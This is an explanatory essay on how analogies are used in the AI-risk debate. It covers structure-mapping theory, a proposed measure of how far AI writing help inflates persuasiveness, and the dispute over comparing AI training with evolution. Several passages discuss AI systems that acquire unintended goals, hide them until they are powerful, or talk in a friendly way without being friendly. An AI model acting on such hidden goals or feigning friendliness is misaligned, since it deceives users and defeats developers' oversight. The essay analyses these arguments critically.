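# How AI writing assistants change arguments by analogy about AI risk

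## Arguments by analogy, and what it means for one to be too persuasive

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar case from its likeness to a familiar one. Such arguments are common in the debate over AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by escaping human control. The systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so people on both sides compare them to things that do, such as evolution, nuclear weapons and kitchen appliances. Many of them now draft their arguments with a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text on request. A model can make a comparison read better in seconds without making it a better reason to believe the conclusion, so readers may end up more confident than they should be.

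### The parts of an analogy

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) treats an analogy as a similarity between relations. The parts of two cases may look nothing alike, as long as they are related in the same way in both. One of Gentner's examples is thinking about electric current as if it were water.

Here the plumbing is the source, the familiar case, and the circuit is the target, the case somebody wants to understand. The mapping is the set of pairings between them: pump with battery, water pressure with voltage, flow of water with current, and narrow stretch of pipe with resistor. At a given pressure, a narrower pipe lets less water through. Under the mapping, this becomes the claim that at a given voltage, a higher resistance lets less current through. A claim carried over this way is a candidate inference, and this one happens to be correct.

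But the same mapping also leads to false inferences. Water pours out of a cut pipe, so by analogy electricity should pour out of a cut wire. The current stops when the wire is cut. Pipes and wires differ in whether their contents can escape, and such a difference is called a disanalogy. It ruins the inference about cut wires but not the one about narrow pipes, because only the first depends on whether the contents can escape.

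Analogical inferences, in Gentner's words, "are not guaranteed to be correct", so people have to check them. The pairings must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target, and it should be relevant to their purpose. An inference about a circuit is easy to check against known facts, because anyone can cut a wire and see what happens. There is much less to check against when the target is an AI system that nobody has built, so a bad inference can go uncorrected for years.

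People also prefer mappings in which causal or mathematical relations connect the pairings over loose lists of similarities, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The plumbing comparison satisfies it because pressure drives flow and narrow pipes restrict it. The preference is mostly sensible, but the causal relations come from the source, and whether the target has matching ones is often what is in dispute.

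An analogy's warrant is how much support it gives its conclusion. Its persuasiveness is how much it changes readers' agreement with that conclusion, whatever the warrant. A pupil who knows only the plumbing story may accept the claims about resistance and cut wires with equal confidence. The analogy is then equally persuasive for both claims, although its warrant differs between them.

### Six comparisons

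The following have all served in the argument over AI risk.

- An alien species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a slide, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, showing an email to humanity from a "Superior Alien Civilization" that will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the PBS presenter Geoff Bennett in 2023 that it was "as if aliens have landed" and people had failed to take it in because the aliens speak good English. Bennett and Cuevas, in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, give the transcript.
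- Nuclear weapons. Hinton drew this comparison on CNN the same week, as BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023) reported. The inference was about diplomacy. Everyone loses a nuclear war and everyone loses if machines take over, so rival powers should be able to reach an agreement.
- The sorcerer's apprentice, the boy who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the fable to make a point about speed: a machine that outpaces its makers may do its damage before they know to turn it off.
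- A raised chimpanzee. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, passed this one on from an art podcast in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. People bring up a baby chimpanzee, or a lion cub, with every care, and as an adult it may attack them anyway. Hinton was using a tiger cub in 2025, according to TechSpot.
- Google Maps. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an organisation that warned of AI catastrophe, pointed out that the program scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick its user. A very capable AI might work the same way.
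- A toaster. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", a line that Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quoted from Andreessen's manifesto.

Most of these analogies have critics. Cotra, for example, thinks Google Maps is a poor match because engineers wrote its code deliberately, and nobody writes a trained system that way. Naming the source of an analogy also does not settle what anyone should conclude from it, so readers cannot assess the argument until the writer states the inference. Hinton used the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue for cooperation, but another writer could use it to argue for secrecy or a monopoly.

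### Explaining, picturing and counting

How much warrant an analogy needs depends on what the writer is using it for.

Some analogies explain a concept. A reader can learn from the route planner what Karnofsky means by a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own calculations. The comparison can explain the term fully and still be no evidence that future AI will be a tool.

Other analogies give the reader a picture. Hinton acknowledged this when he introduced the tiger cub as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". Wiener's fable of the broom is also a picture. It could hardly be evidence, since it never happened, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He had already argued that people can control a fast machine only if information about its behaviour reaches them in time, and he went on to a more ordinary example, a bottle factory set to maximum output that bankrupts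 its owner with unsold stock.

An analogy can also serve as one case in a reference class, a group of similar cases that people use to estimate how often something happens. Hinton reminded the PBS audience that countries did collaborate to make nuclear war less likely, which is a real precedent for cooperation against a shared threat, but only one. Karnofsky drew on a wider set of cases, arguing that practically all software to date can run as a tool, so we should expect the same of more advanced AI by default. An analogy used this way is evidence about probabilities, so the writer should also include the other cases in the class, such as dogs that never attacked their keepers when the argument cites chimpanzees that did.

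An analogy can mislead when a writer offers it as an illustration and the reader takes it as evidence of how likely something is. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a gentle upbringing need not produce a gentle adult. A reader may well come away with a higher estimate of the chance that an AI system will turn out the same way, even though the analogy can't show how likely that is. In the same conversation, Cotra called such analogies "really leaky" and wanted empirical tests to replace them.

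### Where a language model comes in

A model can propose the source, fill in the comparison or polish the prose. Each kind of help can affect warrant and persuasiveness differently.

People are not very good at finding sources for analogies on their own. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a scenario that shared its underlying structure with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. A model that proposes sources could therefore suggest a good comparison that the writer would have missed. It could also produce twenty candidates, from which the writer keeps the one that best suits a conclusion they have already reached, without the reader ever learning about the other nineteen.

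Filling in the comparison means supplying the pairings and the inference once the writer has chosen a source. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested a small version of this task, four-term analogies with the last term missing. On average, people rated the models' completions above human ones. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", the models' "shock" scored 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models showed real skill, but the raters judged how well the completions fit, and a pairing in an argument about AI can fit well and still be false of the target.

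A rewrite can change a claim by dropping a qualification, even when it is meant only to polish the wording. It can also add substance. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy users of a model relied more on statistics and expert opinion in their essays than people who wrote alone. If the statistics are sound and relevant, the argument's warrant may increase. The model can also influence the writer's own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people who wrote with a model that favoured one side leaned towards that side in a later survey.

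### Unwarranted gain

So the fact that AI help makes an argument more persuasive is no complaint against it. The complaint has to be that persuasiveness rose by more than warrant did. Call the difference the unwarranted gain, G:

G = (P_assisted − P_unaided) − (W_assisted − W_unaided)

P is the average shift in readers' agreement with the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 100, from just before to just after they read the text. W is the shift, on the same scale, that informed judges think the text ought to produce in those readers. The writer produced the "unaided" version alone and the "assisted" version with the model.

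In an invented example, the unaided text moves readers by 3.0 points and the assisted text by 5.0, so persuasiveness rises by 2.0. The judges think the unaided text warrants a shift of 2.0 and the assisted text 2.5, so warrant rises by 0.5. G is the difference between the two increases, 1.5 points.

Rearranging the terms shows what G leaves out:

G = (P_assisted − W_assisted) − (P_unaided − W_unaided)

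Each bracket now shows how much one version's persuasiveness exceeds its warrant. In the example, this excess rises from 1.0 to 2.5. The initial 1.0 was already in the writer's own text, so the model did not cause it.

A positive G also doesn't always mean that an argument is too persuasive. Suppose a writer explains a good argument so badly that readers move 1.0 point when they should move 3.0. A model tidies the prose, readers now move 3.0, and the judges still think 3.0 is right. G is 2.0, but nobody has moved too far. An argument is too persuasive when P exceeds W in the version people read, and G measures how far the AI help pushed it in that direction, so anyone assessing a text needs both G and the gap between P and W.

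The weak point is W, because a survey can estimate P but W depends on judgement, and informed people disagree greatly about AI risk. If the judges' estimates of the shift due differ by several points, a G of 1.5 could easily be too small to detect.

### An invented pair of paragraphs

Biological evolution is perhaps the most disputed source of analogies about AI risk. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who often care about other things. Some writers infer that training an AI system to do one thing could produce a system that pursues another. Both paragraphs below are invented, and the first represents a person's own draft.

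> Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. I think we could similarly train an AI system by rewarding one thing and get a system whose goal is close to it but different. I'm not sure how closely the two cases match, because developers can, at least to some extent, inspect a system during training and stop partway, which wasn't possible with evolution. So I treat the comparison as a reason to check what goals a trained system has, not as a prediction.

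The second stands for what a model might return when the writer asks it to make the draft clearer and stronger.

> Evolution optimised for reproduction for hundreds of millions of years, yet it produced a species that invented contraception. Training an AI system follows the same logic. Developers reward the behaviour they want, and training builds whatever internal drives happen to earn the reward. The mismatch stays hidden while the system is weak. Once the system is powerful enough to reshape its surroundings, as humans did, its drives and its developers' aims diverge. Our own history shows that a powerful optimiser does not produce the goals it selects for.

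The polished version improves on the draft by adding an explanation of why a mismatch might go unnoticed, which might make the argument slightly better supported. Its other edits change what the paragraph claims. It replaces "could happen" with "follows the same logic" and drops the sentence about developers who can look and stop, which was the draft's only disanalogy. It also turns a reason to check a system into a general law about optimisers, based on one case.

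### What researchers have tested

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether AI help makes analogies about AI risk more persuasive than they deserve to be, either by measuring unwarranted gain or by any other method. Several studies address closely related questions.

The closest study is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading model, and asked readers who didn't know which was which to judge the paragraphs and their writers. In follow-up tests with 8,798 more readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it had done more to distort how the writer came across. This result bears directly on P, but the study has no counterpart to W. Readers also found the assisted paragraphs more informative,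 so some of the extra persuasiveness may have been justified. The main study used mainstream British political issues and did not single out analogies.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to separating warrant from persuasiveness. It ranked 22 debaters twice, once using an automated judge that applied formal argumentation theory and once using crowd workers who chose the more persuasive of a pair. The formal ranking does not quite measure warrant, since a poor argument can win if the opponent fails to answer it. The crowd workers also agreed with one another only weakly (0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that any estimate of P will need many readers.

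*ARGUS* (2026) compared five methods for generating arguments with the same model. The raters' explanations suggested that analogies and vivid narration helped make an argument persuasive. But a model wrote every argument, so the study has none written without AI for comparison.

Two other studies surveyed people's responses to writing about AI, but neither compared a writer's own text with an AI-assisted version. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a small, informal poll of Americans' responses to written arguments for AI risk. Its author found the results "very confusing". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet about AI, and varied whether the wording made the system sound human.

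AI help does not necessarily raise P. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, and results varied widely between studies. Those studies compared models with people, whereas co-writing calls for comparing a person using a model with the same person writing alone, so the finding does not apply directly. It does mean that even the first bracket in the definition of G could be zero or negative for a particular writer and text.

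## Writing out what is being compared with what

To judge how much support an analogy gives, or to find what a language model added to it, a reader needs the whole comparison written out. Writers usually leave part of it out. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, the source of the term "systematicity", offers a method for filling in what is missing.

### From likeness to inference

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) divides what people know about a case into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes a single object, as "yellow" describes the sun. A relation connects two or more objects, as "revolves around" connects a planet and the sun. Higher-order relations, such as cause, connect other relations. For example, the sun's attraction of the planet causes the planet to revolve around the sun.

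When somebody compares a hydrogen atom with the solar system, the attributes drop out, and nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. Relations carry over, but only some of them. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people take "more massive than" across to the atom and leave "hotter than" behind. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system, which an equation can express:

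F = G × m₁ × m₂ / R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂

Here F is the attraction between the sun and a planet, G is a constant, R is the distance between them, and m and a are the mass and acceleration of each. The atom has an equation of the same form, with electric charges replacing the masses in the first expression. Temperature appears in neither equation. This suggests that a writer can test each likeness they list by asking whether changing it in the source would force anything else there to change. If it wouldn't, the likeness is probably decorative.

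The theory can be turned into a procedure, which Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate with a small example. In the source, Fido chased Fluffy, so Fluffy hid. In the target, Fluffy chased Squeaky.

1. List the objects and relations in each case. The source has two animals, a chase, a hiding and a "so" that links them. The target has two animals and a chase.
2. Line up the relations that are alike, here the two chases. If the wording differs, look for a more general relation that covers both, as "pursued" covers "raced around after" and "repeatedly texted".
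3. Pair the objects by their roles in those relations. The chaser goes with the chaser, so Fido pairs with Fluffy, and Fluffy with Squeaky. Gentner and Forbus call this rule parallel connectivity.
4. Allow each thing only one partner. Fluffy appears in both cases, but the Fluffy of the source already has Squeaky as a partner and cannot also pair with the Fluffy of the target.
5. If more than one set of pairings is possible, prefer the one whose relations are tied together by causes or other higher-order relations.
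6. Copy across whatever the connected system contains in the source and lacks in the target, with the partners swapped in. The result is a candidate inference: Squeaky hid.

*Constraints on analogical inference* (Markman, 1997) describes the last step as "copying with substitution and generation". Generation is needed when something in the source has no partner in the target, so the person making the comparison has to suppose that the target contains something like it. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of caloric, a substance that scientists supposed existed because they were comparing heat with water. Physicists later abandoned the idea.

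### How the Structure-Mapping Engine scores a comparison

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program first built in 1986, carries out these steps. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, demonstrate it on an analogy between water flow and heat flow. In the source, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the target, a metal bar joins a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube.

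The program works from two lists of statements. The water list records that the pressure is greater in the beaker than in the vial, that water flows from one to the other, and that the pressure difference causes the flow. It also records that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid with a flat top. The heat list records that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube, that heat flows between them, and that coffee is a liquid with a flat top, but it doesn't include what causes the heat to flow.

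First the engine makes every local match it can, even if some conflict. "Greater pressure" and "greater width" both match "greater temperature", the two flows match, and so do the two liquids. It then sorts the matches into clusters that follow the pairing rules. Matching the flows pairs water with heat, and matching the liquids pairs water with coffee, so the two matches can't belong to the same mapping. Finally it merges compatible clusters into a complete mapping and projects the inferences.

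The current version scores a cluster by giving each match some points and passing points down from a matched relation to the matches beneath it, so matches inside a deep structure score more than isolated ones. A cruder rule is enough for working by hand. Each matched statement gets one point, and each linking relation in the source that joins two or more matched statements adds one more.

| Reading | Matched statements | Link in the source | Score |
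|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plays the part of temperature | "Greater than" and "flows" | The pressure difference causes the flow | 3 |
| Width plays the part of temperature | "Greater than" and "flows" | None | 2 |
| Water plays the part of coffee | "Liquid" and "flat top" | None | 2 |

Each reading matches two statements, and the first scores higher because of its causal link. It also produces the correct inference, that a difference in temperature causes heat to flow. When Gentner and Forbus ran a similar example with the engine's own scoring, the top cluster scored 0.98 and no other cluster scored more than 0.02.

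The deciding point came entirely from the water list. The program had no information about what makes heat flow, and would have given the comparison the same score if heat flowed for some other reason.

The merging step also allows one strong cluster to exclude everything that conflicts with it. As Forbus and colleagues describe it, the engine starts from the best cluster and adds others only if they are consistent with it. Even so, this shortcut found the same best reading as an exhaustive search in 52 of 56 test analogies.

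### The evolution comparison, written out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI training with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped the human genome for reproductive fitness, and people ended up with a taste for sweet food. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside an AI model in many small steps to improve its results on a training objective. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could likewise leave the model with a goal that nobody intended.

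The table sets out the pairings. The last column marks whether this short version states a pairing or leaves it to the reader.

| Evolution | Training an AI system | Linking relation | Who supplies the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Keeps small changes that do better by some measure | Stated |
| Genome | The numbers that training adjusts | Is what the process changes | Stated |
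| Reproductive fitness | Training objective | Is the measure | Stated |
| Taste for sweet food | Unintended goal | Arose because following it did well by the measure | Stated, but the reader supplies the "because" |
| People | The trained system | Have the taste or goal, and act on it | Reader |
| The surroundings of our ancestors, where sweet food meant calories | The training tasks | Is where the taste or goal served the measure | Reader |
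| Modern surroundings, with calorie-free sweeteners | The world after training | Is where the two come apart | Reader |
| **Inference:** people seek sweetness even when it does nothing for reproduction | The system will seek its goal even when that does nothing for the objective | Follows if the earlier links hold for the target | Projected |

The inference depends on the change of surroundings as well as the four stated pairings, and readers may picture that change differently. One reader might take "the world after training" to mean ordinary use in the week after release, while another might take it to mean a time when AI systems run most of the economy. They might not notice that they are assessing different arguments, one much more alarming than the other.

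The unintended goal is in the target column with the other entries, but nobody has found it by examining the future system that the argument is about. It comes from the comparison, as the thing that would relate to the training objective the way a sweet tooth relates to fitness. Unlike caloric, it may turn out to exist, but it entered the argument in the same way.

The table leaves out developers, who have no counterpart in evolution. A goal is unintended only if somebody intended something else, and evolution had no intentions. Natural selection is already paired with gradient descent, so it shouldn't also be paired with developers. It is better to list developers as unpaired, because an unpaired item is often the source of a disanalogy. The pairings don't show whether the missing counterpart damages the inference, which is a question about warrant.

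An argument also breaks the one-partner rule if it switches between two comparisons that share a source. Somebody could pair natural selection with the market, where customers and companies decide which models to keep and copy. Fitness would then pair with commercial success, and the inference would be about systems that are good at getting themselves adopted. That comparison is reasonable too, but an argument shouldn't start by pairing natural selection with gradient descent and end by pairing it with the market. Readers may be able to follow the switch if they can see both pairings. Smith and Gentner (2010), in *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference*, report that when Markman gave people analogies with two possible sets of pairings, they noticed both but drew inferences from only one.

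### Coherence without truth

The engine tests an analogy only for consistency, and not for Gentner's other two criteria, agreement with known facts and relevance. Falkenhainer and colleagues write that its score reflects "the aesthetics of the particular type of comparison" and not whether the inferences are valid or useful. Gentner had already called the plausibility of an inference "a separate matter" in the 1983 paper.

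The evolution comparison passes the first test as long as the mapping leaves out developers. Passing the second test means little when the target is a future system. Whether the comparison passes the third depends on the writer's purpose. The inference is relevant to an argument for checking what goals a trained system has, because that argument needs only the possibility of a mismatch. A forecast of disaster would need to show that a mismatch is likely and that it would be harmful.

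The hand score shows how far coherence can rise without any new knowledge. The evolution story has four parts:

- a process keeps changes that do better by a measure;
- in the original surroundings, following a certain drive did well by that measure;
- the creature came to have the drive;
- the surroundings changed, so that the drive and the measure came apart.

It depends on two causal links. The first two parts explain the third, and the third and fourth explain why people now seek sweet things that don't nourish them.

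Developers know that the first part is true of gradient descent, because that is how the procedure works. With only that match, the comparison scores 1. If a writer then describes a future AI system as though the other three parts were also true of it, four statements match and both links count. The score rises to 6, although nobody has learned anything new about an AI system.

The inference also looks like a smaller leap. Forbus and colleagues measure extrapolation, the share of an inference that lies outside the matched part of the comparison. The full story has seven statements: the four parts, the two links and the conclusion. If each counts equally, six of the seven are extrapolated at first, and three are once the writer has filled in the target.

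Researchers who build such programs similarly worry that if they write the descriptions by hand, they may choose wording, often without realising it, that leads the program to the answer they wanted. Forbus and colleagues call this tailorability, and prefer to avoid it by using descriptions produced independently. Someone writing about AI risk can do something similar by listing what is known about the target before thinking about the source, or by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the analogy to make the list.

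A language model can also make the list. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one to break stories into events and relabel each event in more general terms. A separate component then aligned the results. "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload" and, more generally, "struggle", which allowed it to match the end of a relationship in another story. Relabelling consistently made the system better at recognising analogous stories, but choosing the right level of generality remained difficult, as did handling causes that the story left unstated.

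Both difficulties arise in arguments about AI. The description "keeps changes that do better by a measure" fits natural selection and gradient descent, but it also fits a restaurant that drops the dishes nobody orders. As the wording becomes more general, a match becomes easier to find and less informative about the target.

### What people do with linked facts

A program's score would matter little here if readers judged analogies differently. Clement and Gentner ran three experiments to test this (*Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, 1989; published in a journal in 1991). They invented the material so that students couldn't answer from what they already knew.

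In one pair of passages, creatures called Tams grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies, and robots gather data from planets with probes. Both sometimes stop using their underbellies or probes, and neither can work in a new place. Each of these facts has a cause, but only one of the causes is the same in both passages. In one version, neither the Tams nor the robots can work elsewhere because their underbellies and probes have become specialised for a single location. The Tams stop grinding because the minerals run out, whereas the robots shut down because their computers overheat. In a second version, the Tams and the robots stop for the same reason but are unable to work elsewhere for different reasons.

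Half the students read both passages and rated each fact, from 1 to 7, on how well it supported the analogy. The other half read only the target passage and rated each fact's importance to it. In the second and third experiments, Clement and Gentner removed the two facts from the target passage and asked students to make a prediction, then rate both facts as predictions. In the third, students had to recall the source passage from memory.

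| Experiment | Students | Read both: shared cause | Read both: different cause | Target only: shared cause | Target only: different cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rating known facts | 48 | 6.28 | 4.89 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
| 2. Rating predictions | 32 | 6.03 | 4.41 | 4.33 | 5.22 |
| 3. Rating predictions, source memorised | 48 | 5.83 | 4.89 | 4.31 | 5.39 |

When students made their own predictions in the second experiment, 53% of the responses from those who knew the analogy predicted the fact with the shared cause, and 12% predicted the other fact. In the third experiment, the figures were 53% and 22%. The effect was weaker when students worked from memory, and it disappeared for one passage whose causes many of them had misremembered.

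The most striking comparison, in the third experiment, is between students who saw only the target and students who knew the analogy. The first group thought the prediction with the shared cause followed less well than its rival, and the second group thought it followed better. But the first group was rating how well each prediction followed from the passage, while the second was rating how well it followed from the analogy. Someone can think that a conclusion follows from an analogy without believing the conclusion. So the experiments show that people use causal links to decide what an analogy implies, but not how much those links change what people believe.

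Some students claimed a shared cause where there was none. In the first experiment, students picked the fact with the different cause in 20 of 96 choices, and in 7 of those they defended it by saying that the causes were alike. Clement and Gentner report that students who did this often invented a matching cause in the target that went beyond the passage or even contradicted it. Seven is a small number, but these students could check the text at any time.

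An experiment by Lassaline (1996), which Forbus and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring belief. Participants read about two fictitious animals that shared some features, and judged how likely the first was to have another feature of the second. Some participants also learned that one of the shared features caused this other feature in the second animal. They judged the inference stronger, although the description of the first animal had not changed. Adding a causal relation unrelated to the inference made no difference.

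The participants were reasonable. If dry skin causes paranoia in one animal, that is some reason to expect paranoia in another animal with dry skin. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely the causal claim is to be true and to hold in the second animal, and the participants had to take the claim on trust. Readers of an argument about AI are in the same position when they are given a fluent explanation of why evolution produced a sweet tooth, followed by "in the same way".

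In two studies by Smith and Gentner, people relied heavily on structure but were also influenced by how plausible the inference was. Considering plausibility gives readers some protection on familiar subjects, but probably less when the subject is a future AI system, since most readers have little idea what would be plausible.

The polished paragraph in the invented example above shows how easily links accumulate. The model added that the mismatch "stays hidden while the system is weak", and that drives and aims diverge once the system is powerful enough to reshape its surroundings, "as humans did". Each addition connects something in the target to something in the source, so the comparison scores higher and probably seems closer. Neither is an observation of an AI system. A writer can find such additions by marking every entry in the table's target column as known or supposed, and writing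 the evidence beside each known one.

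## Judging how much support the analogy gives

Marking each entry in the target column as known or supposed is much like how the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted comparisons in 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Keynes called the accepted similarities between the two cases the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but may or may not be true of the target. Every candidate inference starts in the neutral analogy, and how well it is supported depends on how the known similarities and differences bear on it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for judging this.

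### What the tests require

Counting shared properties doesn't work as a way to judge how much support an analogy gives. There is no settled way to count properties, and the person presenting the analogy picks which ones to list. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other. Some likenesses are also irrelevant, however many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical rules give no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

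In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an acceptable argument by analogy. First, the two cases must share some observable properties. Second, in the source, those properties must be causally related to the property the argument carries over to the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold there. Third, the known differences between the cases must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source. The old comparison of heat with a fluid failed the third requirement when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

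The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these rules as on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His argument fails Hesse's causal condition, because he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to pointed rods, but it was still a good argument. He concluded only that the idea should be tested, writing "Let the experiment be made."

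Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the main ideas of Hesse's rules but reduces them to two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature the argument carries over to the target. This connection can be a causal link, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, meaning there is no known difference between source and target in anything the connection depends on.

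Bartha's method is easiest to see in geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test this, take a proof of the claim about rectangles and see what it uses. One proof relies on the fact that a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The area is the product of two sides, and the perimeter fixes their sum. So the thing to look for in three dimensions is another product with a fixed sum, and there is one. For a box with sides a, b and c,

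volume² = (ab) × (bc) × (ca)

and the surface area fixes the sum ab + bc + ca. The volume is therefore largest when ab, bc and ca are equal, which makes the box a cube. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but only a difference in something the proof uses could have damaged the inference.

An analogy's support also depends on whether a shared cause promotes or hinders the effect. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so something might live on Mars. The case is better for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, because cold makes life harder. A rule that rewards systematicity would wrongly favour life on Mars now, because today's Mars is also frozen and so matches Antarctica more fully.

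Argumentation theory, which studies how people argue in practice, offers a checklist instead. Macagno, Walton and Tindale, in *Analogical Arguments*, list four critical questions:

- Is the claim true in the source?
- Are the source and the target alike in the respects cited?
- Are there important differences between them?
- Is there some other case that is also like the source, but in which the claim is false?

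Macagno and colleagues point out that the questions don't specify which differences are important. Under Bartha's conditions, a difference is important if the connection in the source depends on the feature that differs. Bartha's conditions don't cover the question about other cases, and much of the quarrel over AI analogies is about which other cases to consider.

### The case from evolution at its strongest

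Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast of catastrophe on more than the analogy with evolution, though critics sometimes write as if that analogy were their only argument.

1. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people came to want things that had merely gone along with it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, until technology produced Oreos and Doritos.
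2. Gradient descent also shapes a system by its results, and nobody writes its goals in by hand.
3. So the link between what developers reward and what the system ends up pursuing is likely to be complicated too.
4. Some of the complications will stay hidden until the system has options it lacked in training, has reflected on its own goals or has built successors.
5. Developers can't repair what they haven't found, and a system powerful enough to kill everyone leaves them no second attempt.

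Evolution is the source for the third step, and the Oreos give some support to the fourth. The remaining steps need their own evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in the book, saying that the situation would be different if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions. Showing that evolution alone can't establish a catastrophe therefore doesn't refute them, though a writer who predicts a catastrophe from evolution alone has left out most of the argument.

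The third step meets Bartha's first condition reasonably well. Two things help to explain why people like sweet food and mostly have no overriding wish to maximise their descendants. First, sweetness and calories went together in our ancestors' environment, so a creature that wanted sweetness did as well as one that wanted nourishment. Second, genes can influence how a brain grows, but they can't specify everything its owner will want. If either also holds for AI training, the analogy has some support. Most of the dispute is about whether they do.

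### A small genome and billions of parameters

Coarse control is the easier of the two to attack. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) writes that the animals in each generation perform many billions of steps of learning between them, but what they learned is lost when they die. Selection keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Pope was discussing sudden jumps in ability, but made the corresponding point about goals in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that evolution worked on the learning process indirectly, through the genome, while researchers train the whole system.

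Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise the same objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. They agree that natural selection and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments according to some objective, but say that "the similarities basically stop there". They compare evolution to training one program that then trains a second. They find it unsurprising that the second program might pick up quirks that nobody could predict from the first program's objective, but think this reveals little about AI training, where developers train a network directly and know both the objective and the data.

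Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted the difference in an online supplement to their book that they finished in August 2025. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Each base is one of four, so it takes two bits to record. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. File size is only a rough guide to how much either process has learned, but the two sides agree on the direction of the difference.

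They disagree about what follows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small size of the human genome is partly why people are kind. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, but the genome was too small to encode a complete guide to faking friendship. Genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to get the same effect. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that talks in a friendly way without being friendly.

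This is a serious reply, but it changes the argument. Evolution was first a model of what AI training will do, but here it is a contrast. The conclusion has also changed, from "the goal will be hard to predict" to "the goal is unlikely to resemble human kindness". If gradient descent differs from natural selection in a way that matters this much, a writer can't also assume that the goals it produces will be just as hard to predict. That claim needs a reason that applies to gradient descent itself.

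Pope also imagined a company, Evo-inc, that used landmines as hubcaps. Its accidents would tell us little about car makers that don't use landmines. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* replies that if such a company had still built the world's best cars until recently, that would be worth knowing when deciding whether to trust other makers. This seems right, and it supports the weak conclusion that a process can be extremely good at producing capable things and still have a terrible flaw. It doesn't show that the next process has the same flaw.

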